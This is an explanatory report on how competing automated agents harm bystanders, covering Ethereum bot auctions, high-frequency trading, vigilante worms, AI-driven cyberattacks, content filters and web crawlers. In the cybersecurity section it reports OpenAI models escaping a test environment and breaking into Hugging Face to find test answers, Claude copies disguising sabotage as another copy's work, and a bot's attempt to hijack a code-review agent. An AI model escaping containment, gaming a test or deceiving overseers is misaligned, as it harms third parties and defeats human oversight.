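Bots that trade on Ethereum have imposed larger costs. Ethereum is a public ledger on which people trade digital currencies, and it records transactions in batches called blocks. Each transaction uses computation, measured in "gas", and its sender offers a price per unit. In 2019, the miners who assembled the blocks usually put the transactions with the highest offers first. When a bot found a profitable trade that only one trader could make, it had to outbid the other bots for an earlier place in the block.

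*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes one of these auctions, from November 2018. Somebody had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. Whoever exploited the mistake could gain 0.79 ether, then about $267. Two bots started bidding at about 25 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and placed a total of 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The last bid was above 8,856 gwei. At the amount of gas the winner used, it would have cost about 1 ether, more than the trade was worth.

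The bots avoided that loss because a miner had already accepted earlier bids of about 134 gwei. The winner paid roughly $5, and the loser paid about $1.50 because Ethereum also charges for failed transactions.

The person who made the typing error lost far more than either bot paid. Other people who had made such mistakes left public messages begging a bot to return their money. But one bot with no rivals would have taken just as much, so the contest between the bots didn't cause this loss. The fees were a transfer from the bots to the miner.

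Bidding wars affect other users because a block has limited room. Failed bids take up space, and high bids raise the price that everyone else must offer. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a survey of research on this kind of trading, lists congestion and higher fees for regular users among the side effects.

The size of that increase in fees is uncertain. In January 2021 a project called Flashbots opened a private channel for sending bids to miners. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) reports that gas prices fell steeply that April, while miners were adopting the channel, and rose again from September, when its use declined. The two nearest upgrades to Ethereum came too late to explain the fall. The timing fits the idea that public auctions had been raising everyone's fees, but this is only a correlation, and demand for transactions may have changed at the same time.

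Since 2022, specialised firms called builders have assembled most Ethereum blocks, and bots bid to have builders include their trades. According to *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026), this system filters out most losing bids before they reach the blockchain. It has also concentrated power. Mancino and Sevim cite a finding that two builders produced over 85% of blocks.

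*Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes an upgrade that will write the division between builders and the validators who propose blocks into Ethereum's rules. The upgrade is due on a test network on 15 December 2026 but has no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

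Moving the auction didn't stop bots from exploiting users directly. In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before someone else's purchase, raising the price that person pays, and sells just afterwards. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* counted more than a million such attacks between May 2020 and March 2022, 48% of them through the private channel. But those users were the bots' targets rather than bystanders to their rivalry.

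### When attempts are almost free

On cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, such as Base and Optimism, bots often compete by sending huge numbers of transactions without knowing whether there is anything to gain. Each transaction checks for a profitable trade only when it runs. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) found that one type of this speculative trading used more than half the gas on Base, Optimism and similar networks. Wang and colleagues report that such bots paid less than a quarter of the fees on Base and Optimism in early 2025, and that only 6–12% of their attempts produced a trade. Per unit of gas, then, the bots paid less than a third as much as everyone else.

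Wang and colleagues model bots that keep joining until their combined spending on attempts equals their expected winnings. Suppose the opportunities in one block are worth $100. If an attempt costs 1 cent, the bots will make about 10,000 attempts. If it costs 10 cents, they will make about 1,000. The bots spend $100 in both cases, but at the higher price the network processes only a tenth as many attempts.

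Base's history broadly fits this model. The network expanded its capacity after an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 made networks like it cheaper to run. By June 2025 the bots' gas use had grown 184-fold and everyone else's 11.4-fold. Some of the cost fell on people who weren't trading. Etherscan and other services that let programmers look up blockchain records announced that they would end free access for Base because handling so many transactions had become expensive.

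In June 2025 Base cut its capacity target by 29%. Over the next 30 days the bots' gas use fell by 34% and ordinary use fell by 24%, so the cut also affected the people it was meant to help. Base later raised its minimum fee in several steps. The bots' daily gas use fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026, although Wang and colleagues accept that other factors may have contributed.

In July 2025 Base also replaced its single auction every two seconds with ten auctions of 200 milliseconds each. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, compared 3,032 bot accounts with 8,053 accounts that were similarly active but didn't compete for priority. They estimate that the change cut the bots' priority fees by 59%.

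They argue that ordinary users pay these fees through worse prices when they trade. Their study doesn't measure those prices, so the users' share of the saving is unknown, and the bots may have kept some of it as profit. Shorter auctions probably bring some real saving, because prices have less time to drift apart. Anchuri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which losses to this kind of trading fell by 20% to 70% when the time between blocks shrank from 12 seconds to a tenth of a second.

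Shorter auctions don't end the competition, and speed decides some outcomes. In up to 2.7% of contested opportunities on Base, weighted by value, a higher bid lost to a lower one that arrived earlier.

### The race to reach an old price

On stock exchanges, speed matters much more, because fast traders race to accept out-of-date offers before slower firms can cancel them. Exchanges handle messages one at a time, so somebody wins even if everyone sees the news at the same moment.

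These races were hard to measure because ordinary market data record the winner's trade but not the losers' failed attempts. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which Britain's financial regulator obtained through a legal request. They examined 2.2 billion messages about 350 large companies' shares over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to accept or cancel offers for the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and some succeeded while others failed.

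The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average prize was about £2. Races accounted for about 22% of all trading in those shares by value. Six firms won 82% of the races and took about 80% of the shares traded in them, but had posted only 42% of the offers that racers accepted, so slower participants paid much of the prize money.

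Investors pay for races for speed through the spread, the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell. Firms that post offers widen the gap to cover what they expect to lose in races. Aquilina and colleagues divided the race profits by the value of trading outside races and got 0.53 basis points, or about 50p on a £10,000 trade. The average spread was just over 3 basis points, so they estimate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper by this measure.

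They estimate the total prize at about £60 million a year in Britain. Extrapolating from nine weeks of data from one exchange, they put it at $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. These figures measure what the racers win, much of which is a transfer from investors. The waste is what firms spend on microwave links, special hardware and skilled engineers to gain a few microseconds. As in the earlier contest model, strong competition can push that spending close to the value of the prize.

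Aquilina and colleagues think households needn't worry about this cost when planning their savings. A pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares would lose about £50,000, spread over all its members.

Automation has also saved investors money. Firms that post offers earn the spread, and each can attract more trades by narrowing it slightly. Software lets them update many offers at once without paying many traders. Aquilina and colleagues, though critical of the speed race, write that the move from human to electronic trading clearly lowered the cost of trading. They cite several studies of the decline, including one by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011).

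Most of that decline came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms still measured the speed race in thousandths of a second around 2011, and only later in millionths and billionths. The timing suggests that investors gained much more from automation and competition to offer better prices than from the latest increases in speed. Exchanges could in principle separate competition on price from competition on speed, for example by processing orders in frequent batches instead of one by one.

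### When every shopper switches at once

Price competition can also become unstable, as in the energy market that Reid and colleagues imagine. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Three suppliers each charge 20 cents a unit and have 10,000 customers, 9,000 of whom use shopping agents. All households use the same amount of energy. Each supplier has bought enough energy for 12,000 households in advance at 18 cents a unit, and must pay 30 cents a unit for any more.

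Supplier A cuts its price to 19.9 cents. All 18,000 agents at the other two suppliers switch to A, which now has 28,000 customers. Its average cost rises to (12,000 × 18 + 16,000 × 30) / 28,000, or about 24.9 cents, so it loses 5 cents on every unit. It raises its price to 25 cents, and the agents leave for B, where the same thing happens.

| Stage | A's price | B's price | C's price | Where the agents go |
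|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 20 | 20 | A |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 20 | B |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 20 | C |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Whichever supplier cuts first |

The bystanders are the 1,000 customers without agents at each supplier. At stage 2, A's remaining customers pay 25 cents a unit for energy that cost them 20 cents before the contest. A household that uses 250 units a month pays an extra $12.50 each month this lasts. People with agents keep finding the lowest price until stage 4, when they pay more too.

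The trouble comes from agents switching at the same time, not from shopping around. If only a tenth of the other suppliers' agents switched in the first week, A would have 11,800 customers, within the 12,000 it had planned for. It could return its price to 20 cents before it ran short, and its customers would have had a small price cut.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a related scenario, also hypothetical, in which households' AI agents trade electricity on an open market. A small price rise prompts many agents to react the same way, which pushes the price higher until profit-taking or an outside shock ends the rise.

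Experiments give some reason to expect shopping agents to behave alike. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose among eight products in a mock online shop, over 200 trials with the positions shuffled. The agents had systematic preferences that sellers could exploit, which the researchers tested by having a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents. If many shoppers used the same model, one rewritten listing could attract them all, with no change in price or quality. But the mock shop had a fixed stock of products and no sellers who ran short, so the experiment can't show whether a price cycle would follow. The operator of a real marketplace could check how many agents switch within minutes of a small price change, and whether the seller then raises its price.

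### What the contestants bid with

Who bears the loss depends largely on what the competitors bid. If they bid money, and whoever controls the prize receives it, the war mostly moves money from one party to another. When two hotels' agents outbid each other for an advertising slot on a website, the website gains what the hotels lose. Guests are harmed only if the hotels can pass the cost on to them, or if the bidding prices out a smaller hotel that would have served them better.

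If sellers bid by offering customers better terms, customers gain. Automated market-making has mostly worked this way. The gain can disappear if the sellers can't sustain their prices, or if their agents learn to stop undercutting one another, as Anthropic's pricing agents did.

Outsiders lose most clearly when agents compete by using resources that other people supply or share. A ticket bot that reloads a page a thousand times a minute pays almost nothing for each attempt, while the site pays for servers and other customers wait. Charging for each attempt helps outsiders only if it discourages bots more than it discourages people.

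## Do automated cyberattacks and defences stay on target?

A ticket bot slows down other people's servers while trying to buy something, but some hostile programs compete for control of other people's computers. Most of the owners don't know about the contest. In two such contests, one side set out to make the internet safer. Both involved simple programs that followed fixed rules, not modern AI.

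### A worm that removed another worm

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster (a program that copies itself between computers) was spreading through a security hole in Windows. A second worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same hole on 18 August. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch for the hole and restarted the computer. It also kept searching for more computers to infect, and these searches flooded networks with traffic.

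Air Canada passengers in Vancouver had to queue and check in by hand after the Welchia worm disrupted the airline's reservation system, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*. In Kentucky, the worm interfered with state computers that handled food stamps, child support and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Hundreds, possibly thousands, of the state's computers had trouble.

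The US Navy's experience is the clearest evidence that Welchia, the worm meant to remove Blaster, did harm of its own. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out of its network but could not yet detect Welchia, which brought web services on 50,000 computers almost to a standstill, as Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports. Blaster would probably have caused none of this disruption. On networks that Blaster had already infected, the spillover from Welchia is only the disruption beyond what Blaster would have caused anyway, which is much harder to estimate.

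Some security researchers had been debating whether "defensive worms" could be a good idea. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a Berkeley researcher, wrote on a security mailing list that the Navy's trouble should end the debate.

### Disabling a device to keep it from an enemy

In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of insecure devices and used them to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, as Tripwire recounts. BrickerBot, which researchers first noticed in April 2017, attacked the same kinds of device so that Mirai couldn't take them over. Its anonymous author, who used the name Janit0r, said it disabled only the devices it failed to secure.

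On 10 April 2017, customers of the Californian internet provider Sierra Tel lost their internet and telephone connections. The company took nearly two weeks to repair all the modems. Janit0r said that BrickerBot had been active on the network, but that other malware, probably Mirai, had just infected the same modems and might have caused some of the trouble. The exact cause is unclear, according to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*.

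The scale of a later outage in India is also uncertain. Bose's *Was It "BrickerBot"?* reports that about 60,000 modems at the state-owned provider BSNL were affected in July 2017. BSNL's chairman said nearly 2,000 were, according to Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017). Another provider, MTNL, reported that about 10,000 customers in Delhi had lost service. Janit0r claimed responsibility, but neither company confirmed the claim. Some of the modems also sent people to advertising or pornographic sites, which serves no purpose in an attack meant to disable modems, so other malware may have done part of the damage.

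BrickerBot mostly hit the kind of device it was designed to attack, so in a narrow sense it stayed on target. The devices' owners were still bystanders to the contest between Janit0r and Mirai. Janit0r defended the attacks by arguing that insecure devices endanger everyone else, and that BSNL blamed its customers for a weakness that changing a password would not fix. If Janit0r was right about the passwords, BrickerBot cut people off because of a fault they couldn't repair.

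The benefits are harder to measure than the outages. Janit0r claimed to have disabled 10 million devices, but even an accurate count wouldn't show how many attacks those devices would have joined. SC Media reports that when Janit0r retired the program, the hacker called it a technical success but worried that it was making people take the threat from insecure devices less seriously.

### How a defence reaches outsiders

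A defender who wants to hit only the attacker has to find the attacker first. Suppose someone takes over a dental clinic's computer and uses it to attack a bank. The bank's software detects an attack coming from the clinic. If it responds by disabling the clinic's computer, patients lose their appointments and the attacker moves to another machine.

The bank could try to trace the attack further back. If the attack passed through three computers, the bank must correctly identify the previous machine three times to find the attacker. With a 90% chance of success at each step, it would find the attacker about 73% of the time (0.9³).

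Attackers can also plant false evidence. The email worm Sobig.F forged its return addresses using names from its victims' address books, so an innocent person could get the blame. Copies of the language model Claude, running as agents on a shared server, also disguised their sabotage as another copy's work.

A defence can harm outsiders even if it never touches anyone else's machine. When the Welchia worm reached the US State Department in September 2003, officials quarantined the network used by the system that checks visa applicants for criminal records and links to terrorism. The system was unavailable from noon until 9 p.m., and the department issued no visas until it could run the checks. IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* reports a spokeswoman's statement that the worm never infected the system and that the precautions alone made it unavailable. The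 quarantine delayed applicants, although letting the worm in might have delayed them longer.

During the outages in India, internet users could no longer use two common tools for controlling computers remotely, according to Bose. The block made it harder to attack modems, but it also stopped people from using the tools for ordinary work.

### A contest on an isolated network

The Cyber Grand Challenge avoided these problems by giving the programs no outside systems to attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines, the finalists from more than 100 teams, spent nearly twelve hours finding flaws in new software, repairing their own copies and looking for weaknesses in their opponents'. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes the network as purpose-built and "air-gapped", meaning it was not connected to any other network.

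The machines earned points for protecting computers, finding vulnerabilities and keeping their software working properly. A machine that made a program safe by switching it off would have given up points. On a real network, the points for working software would reflect the interests of the people who use it.

Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the result proof that defence at machine speed was possible (DARPA, 2016). It was good evidence of that, since the machines could fix flaws in seconds, while people usually take months. But every opponent in the final was known to be a legitimate target, so the result can't show how often such machines would misidentify an attacker on the internet.

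### How much the machines decide in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and over a weekend gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) calls it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attack as autonomous from start to finish, but the company didn't yet know who was responsible.

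Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI's staff had asked for advanced attacks inside the test, but the models chose Hugging Face as a target themselves.

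AI did much of the defensive work too. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through detection software that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. People still had a large part in the response, and the company later changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

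Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A victim without that option might have taken longer to find out whose data the attackers had reached.

The attack also used third parties' systems. The agents launched it from an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face later clarified that nobody had hacked Modal itself, as Fortune (2026) reports, and Modal stated that no other customer's work was affected. OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read information in the other two. The incident also created a small task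 for Hugging Face's users, whom the company advised to replace their access tokens, which are passwords for programs.

The attack itself caused these harms, not any fighting between the attacking and defending AI systems. The attacking agents would have used the Modal customer's application even if Hugging Face had relied entirely on human defenders.

AI systems came into more direct conflict between 21 and 28 February 2026, when a bot called hackerbot-claw attacked software projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and others (InfoQ, *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*, 2026). One project used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to review proposed changes. The bot tried to turn that agent against the project, but Claude Code detected the attempt and refused within 82 seconds, according to the security company Pillar Security.

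That exchange did no reported harm to outsiders. The wider campaign did more damage. According to daily.dev, it deleted 178 releases of Trivy, a security tool. Anyone who needed one of those releases could have been harmed, but by an ordinary attack rather than a conflict between AI agents. It is also unclear how independent the bot was. Its profile described it as autonomous, but Pillar Security suspects a person set the strategy and left the individual steps to the software.

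In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which agents targeted a real software project. The test did not involve AIs competing against each other, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no real-world harm from it.

None of these cases includes documented harm to a third party from AI systems attacking and defending against each other. Such harm may have gone unreported, because a customer who loses service for an hour seldom learns whether the attack or the defence caused the outage.

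### Acting fast at home

The strongest reason to automate defence is that waiting for people to act can endanger outsiders too. A month before Welchia arrived, Microsoft had released the patch that would have protected the Navy, but the Navy was still testing it. A Navy official later wished they had installed it two days earlier.

Delays in installing patches matter more now. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech on AI and financial stability, warned that attackers can study a new patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Breeden also thinks it unlikely that people can approve everything an agent does. The monitoring company Datadog, one of hackerbot-claw's targets, argues that defenders must use language models to keep pace with attackers who do.

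But the Navy had good reason to test patches, since earlier ones had caused problems. Breeden cites a more recent case, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted businesses in 2024.

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is and how likely the patch is to be faulty. Suppose that either an attack or a faulty patch would stop 50,000 computers for a day. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 50 per day, delaying the patch for a day of testing loses 1,000 computer-days on average. If 1 patch in 200 is faulty and testing always catches the fault, testing prevents an average loss of only 250 computer-days, so it is better to install the patch at once. If the chance of an attack is only 1 in 1,000 per day, the delay loses an average of 50 computer-days, so testing is worthwhile. AI that finds and exploits flaws faster strengthens the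 case for installing patches at once.

### Striking back

Patching affects the defender's own computers and the people who depend on them, while striking back disables someone else's computers. If Hugging Face had automatically disabled the machine attacking it, it could have shut down the Modal customer's application. Tracing the attack accurately would not have prevented this, because that machine really was the source.

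The network security company F5 argued that the good intentions behind BrickerBot couldn't justify breaking the law. Constellation Research's *'Vigilante' Malware Brickerbot* objects on more practical grounds that an uncontrolled program like this will eventually disable the wrong device. The program has no way to check whether the owner depends on that device for work or medical care.

Supporters of striking back can reply that an attack hurts outsiders for as long as it lasts, and that the owner of the attacking computer may never respond to a warning. But the defender can often block traffic from that computer instead. This also blocks the clinic's legitimate messages to the bank, but the clinic can still treat its patients, and the bank can undo the block in seconds if it was a mistake. Blocking works less well against a flood like the one that hit Dyn, because it can fill the victim's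 connection before the traffic reaches any filter.

In that case the company that hosts the attacking computer can often help. GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed hackerbot-claw's account. A host can usually check who owns the account and warn them, which a stranger's software cannot do, but this takes time. Striking back automatically would be faster but could start a fight between two victims. If an attack on the bank came through the clinic, and both had software that struck back, the bank's response would look like a new attack to the clinic.

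Better incident data could resolve much of this uncertainty. For each attack, investigators would need to record whether it came from the attacker's own computer and whether the first suspect turned out to be the right one. If only 10 attacks in 100 came from the attackers' own machines, automatic strikes at the source would hit outsiders' machines in the other 90 cases. Investigators would also need to record whether disabling a machine ended the attack or it continued from another one, because strikes that seldom end attacks are hard to justify even when they hit the right machine.

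To judge how fast defence affects a network's own users, investigators could compare similar networks that block suspicious activity automatically with networks that wait for a person's approval. They could count the hours of service that legitimate users lose on each, including hours lost to mistaken blocks and faulty patches. If automation prevented 1,000 hours of outage and caused 300, users would be better off overall, but the users who lost service might not be the ones who were spared an outage. If both attacker and defender used AI systems, investigators would need logs from both to tell whether a customer lost service before the defence responded or because of it.

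## Who is shut out when filters and generators compete?

Software that blocks suspicious traffic sometimes blocks legitimate users, and online platforms have the same problem with content. Some people use software to produce songs, essays or posts in bulk, or to copy web pages, while others use software to detect and block this activity, and each side adapts to the other. People who write their own essays or visit pages by hand risk being blocked by mistake.

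Suppose a platform receives 50,000 uploads a day from people and 50,000 from machines. Its filter scores each upload for how machine-made it looks and blocks everything above a threshold. At first it blocks 95% of machine uploads and wrongly blocks 1% of human ones, or 500 a day. Then the generators improve, and the same threshold stops only 60% of machine uploads. To block 95% again, the platform lowers the threshold, and the filter wrongly blocks 3% of human uploads, or 1,500 a day.

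| Situation | Machine uploads let through | Human uploads blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original generators, original threshold | 2,500 | 500 |
| Better generators, original threshold | 20,000 | 500 |
| Better generators, lower threshold | 2,500 | 1,500 |

The lower threshold stops 17,500 more machine uploads, but also 1,000 more uploads from people who did nothing differently. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A spam song may waste a few seconds of a listener's time, but a musician whose song is blocked may lose income.

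### Posts and videos removed by mistake

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that one or two in every ten of the millions of removals it had been making each day may have been mistakes. Even at one million removals a day, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes daily. Meta made those removals under all of its rules, so only some of them were part of the competition between filters and spam software.

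Meta's estimate is the share of removals that are mistakes, while the 1% in the example is the share of human uploads that are wrongly blocked. The two can differ widely. If people upload a million items and machines upload 50,000, a filter with the original error rates wrongly blocks 10,000 human items and correctly blocks 47,500 machine ones, so about 17% of its removals are mistakes.

YouTube made its filter stricter in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many human reviewers away from work. It let its software remove more videos without human review, accepting that it would make more mistakes. From April to June it removed more than 11 million videos, nearly twice as many as in the previous three months. It restored about half of the videos whose owners appealed, up from about a quarter. YouTube's own decision caused most of this increase, since evasion did not suddenly improve.

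Owners appealed fewer than 3% of those removals. Some of the owners who didn't appeal probably deserved to lose their videos, but others may not have known how to appeal or may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble. The number of successful appeals is therefore only a minimum for the number of mistaken removals.

### Essays that look machine-made

In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test. The detectors wrongly labeled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study.

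The likely cause is low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict each next word. AI-generated text tends to be predictable, but so does the writing of someone with a limited English vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the detectors made far fewer mistakes. When the American essays were simplified, the detectors made more. An honest student could therefore avoid a false accusation by using ChatGPT to revise an essay, even though detectors are meant to flag AI-generated text.

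Cheating students could escape detection just as easily. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write college admission essays, then told it to rewrite them in more literary language. Detection rates fell from as high as 100% to at most 13%.

Turnitin, which sells an AI detector, reported that non-native writers faced a significantly higher error rate only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it suggests. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites this finding and also describes anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. Turnitin has an interest in the result, but if the finding is right, schools could avoid much of the unfairness by not testing short texts.

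Detectors also misjudge longer texts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites medical informatics research in which detectors wrongly flagged up to about 8% of human-written manuscripts as AI-generated for some types of journal.

Comparing TOEFL essays with American ones leaves some doubt about the cause, because the writers and topics differ as well as the English. *Style as a Confound* (2026) instead compares original and edited versions of the same academic texts by non-native writers, so that only the language changes.

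An AI detector gives only a label and a score, so a writer who wants to challenge the result has little evidence to dispute. A plagiarism checker, by comparison, can show the copied source.

### Songs by real musicians

Deezer, a music-streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), a company announcement from October. On peak days, these tracks make up more than half of all new tracks. In August 2025, Deezer received nearly 30,000 a day, about a fifth of uploads, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

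These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters use bots to play tracks and collect royalties. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that services pay royalties from a shared pool according to usage, so fake plays can take money from real musicians. If a service pays out $1 million for 100 million plays and 2 million are fake, other musicians lose $20,000. Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from royalty payments, so only undetected ones can reduce musicians' royalties there.

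AI tracks probably aren't the main source of fraud on Deezer. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all streams on the platform were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 1–3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they accounted for about a tenth to a third of the fraud, so a perfect AI filter would leave most of it in place.

Wrongly labelling a song as AI-generated is becoming more harmful to its musician. Deezer already excludes tracks it identifies as AI-generated from its recommendations, and before the end of 2026 it will let listeners filter them out of search results. It also plans to delete tracks it links to fraud or that nobody has played for several months, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. A little-known musician whose song was wrongly labelled would lose recommendations, making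 it more likely that nobody plays the song.

On a peak day, Deezer receives somewhat fewer than 90,000 tracks that aren't fully AI-generated. Wrongly labelling even 0.1% of them as AI-generated would affect up to 90 tracks a day. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't reliably pick out the AI-generated songs in a blind test, so listening to a song wouldn't settle an appeal. The musician might need early drafts or studio recordings as proof.

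### Readers and web crawlers

Crawlers, which copy web pages in bulk, can shut people out of a site that has no filter. People normally send Duke University's library catalogue about one request a second, but the rate was above 40 when bots overwhelmed it (Duke University Libraries, *Impact of Bots*). A small organisation that publishes water-quality data for New York State estimated that 80–95% of its traffic came from AI bots, which slowed the site for everyone else (*Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip*, 2025).

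Wikipedia can absorb more traffic because it keeps copies of popular pages in caches around the world. But crawlers also request obscure pages, which its main data centres often have to supply. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that bots make 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. A bot therefore produces about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic per page view as a person. Wikimedia's engineers try to block such crawlers before readers notice problems, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper.

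In May 2026, half of outside queries to Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, timed out during a partial outage (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026). Its users include researchers and librarians. Wikimedia later found that agents operated by OpenAI had sent hundreds of thousands of queries and had potentially contributed to the outage (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026), but their share of the blame is uncertain.

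The University of North Carolina library kept an unusually detailed record of how a site and its crawlers adapt to each other. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff began by blocking individual internet addresses. In late 2024 the crawlers spread their requests over hundreds of thousands of addresses, each sending about ten a minute in short bursts. The library blocked any address that reached 80 requests in five minutes, and later lowered the limit to 60. Each time, the crawlers soon returned at a slightly slower pace.

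Staff then noticed that the bots narrowed their searches by far more categories than a person would. Searches combining "Finnish" and "Music" rose from 15 in all of November to 11,329 on 4 December. Staff blocked addresses that used too many categories at once, which cut weekly requests from 3.6 million to about 673,000. The block worked for nearly a month, until the crawlers began using fewer categories.

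The library then turned to much blunter defences, blocking all 256 addresses in a group when one of them sent abusive traffic. Many of the addresses belonged to home internet connections, and Casden and colleagues suspect that the crawlers used a residential proxy network, which can route traffic through apps on people's devices. A family could lose access because they, or a neighbour, had installed an app without understanding what it did.

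The library also briefly blocked all of China. The traffic moved to Brazil, then to other countries when the library blocked Brazil too. The catalogue was already failing when the China ban began, so the ban took little away from readers there at first. But readers in a blocked country would have stayed shut out even if the catalogue had recovered for everyone else.

The library finally succeeded with a better filter, Cloudflare's Turnstile, after two commercial ones had let bots through or cost too much. Turnstile examines a visitor's browser and behaviour, usually without asking the person to do anything. The library used it only for the searches that strained the server most, challenged each visitor at most once a day, and exempted people on campus. The server's load returned to normal within hours. In the first four months, staff learned of only two cases in which Turnstile had caused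 trouble for legitimate users.

Duke uses Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's computer solve a small calculation. If the calculation takes one second, a reader who does it once a day will hardly notice, but a crawler that has to repeat it for 600,000 requests needs about a week of computing time. This method, called proof of work, is weaker against crawlers whose owners can pay for that time. Anubis's documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026).

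Duke warns that people are more likely to be blocked if they are off campus, use an older browser, or have turned off cookies or JavaScript. Anyone who can't fix the problem can fill in a form, and staff usually respond within five business days, which may be too late for someone with a deadline the next day.

*Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2025) reports that museums and libraries have worried that restrictions might block welcome visitors more effectively than they block bots. In a discussion of *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a user of the bot filter Anubis on two Finnish publishing services wrote that it had cut traffic by 60–70% with no reports of blocked visitors. But many people who can't open a page leave without complaining, so if Anubis blocked 100 readers and one in 50 complained, staff would hear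 from only two.

A filter's mistakes can also spread across the sites that share it. In May 2026, 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare, so someone whose browser is flagged as suspicious by its software may have trouble on many of them. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Publishers had reason to welcome this, since *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 OpenAI's crawler fetched about 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with about 14 for Google's search crawler.

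### When bots only seem to fight

Counting blocks or reversals can make a contest look more intense than it is. Wikipedia's approved bots, which are scripts that do routine maintenance, made about 15% of all edits in 2014. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova and colleagues studied ten years of edits in 13 language editions. They counted reverts, which are edits that undo an earlier one, and found that bots undid one another's work for years. They concluded that conflict emerges even among helpful bots that nobody designed to fight.

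Geiger and Halfaker disagreed. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), they sorted bots' reverts of other bots by purpose. In English Wikipedia articles, 45% of these reverts repaired double redirects and 49% maintained links between language editions. They could identify only 1.39% as fights, though they acknowledge that they probably missed some. Across all the editions they studied, 3.5% might have been conflict.

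Bots that fix double redirects can look like they are fighting when they are cooperating. Suppose the page "Car" sends readers to "Automobile". An editor moves that article to "Motor car", so one bot updates the redirect. A year later, another editor moves the article back, and a second bot restores the old redirect. The second bot exactly reversed the first bot's edit, but both edits were correct when they were made, and readers reached the right article each time.

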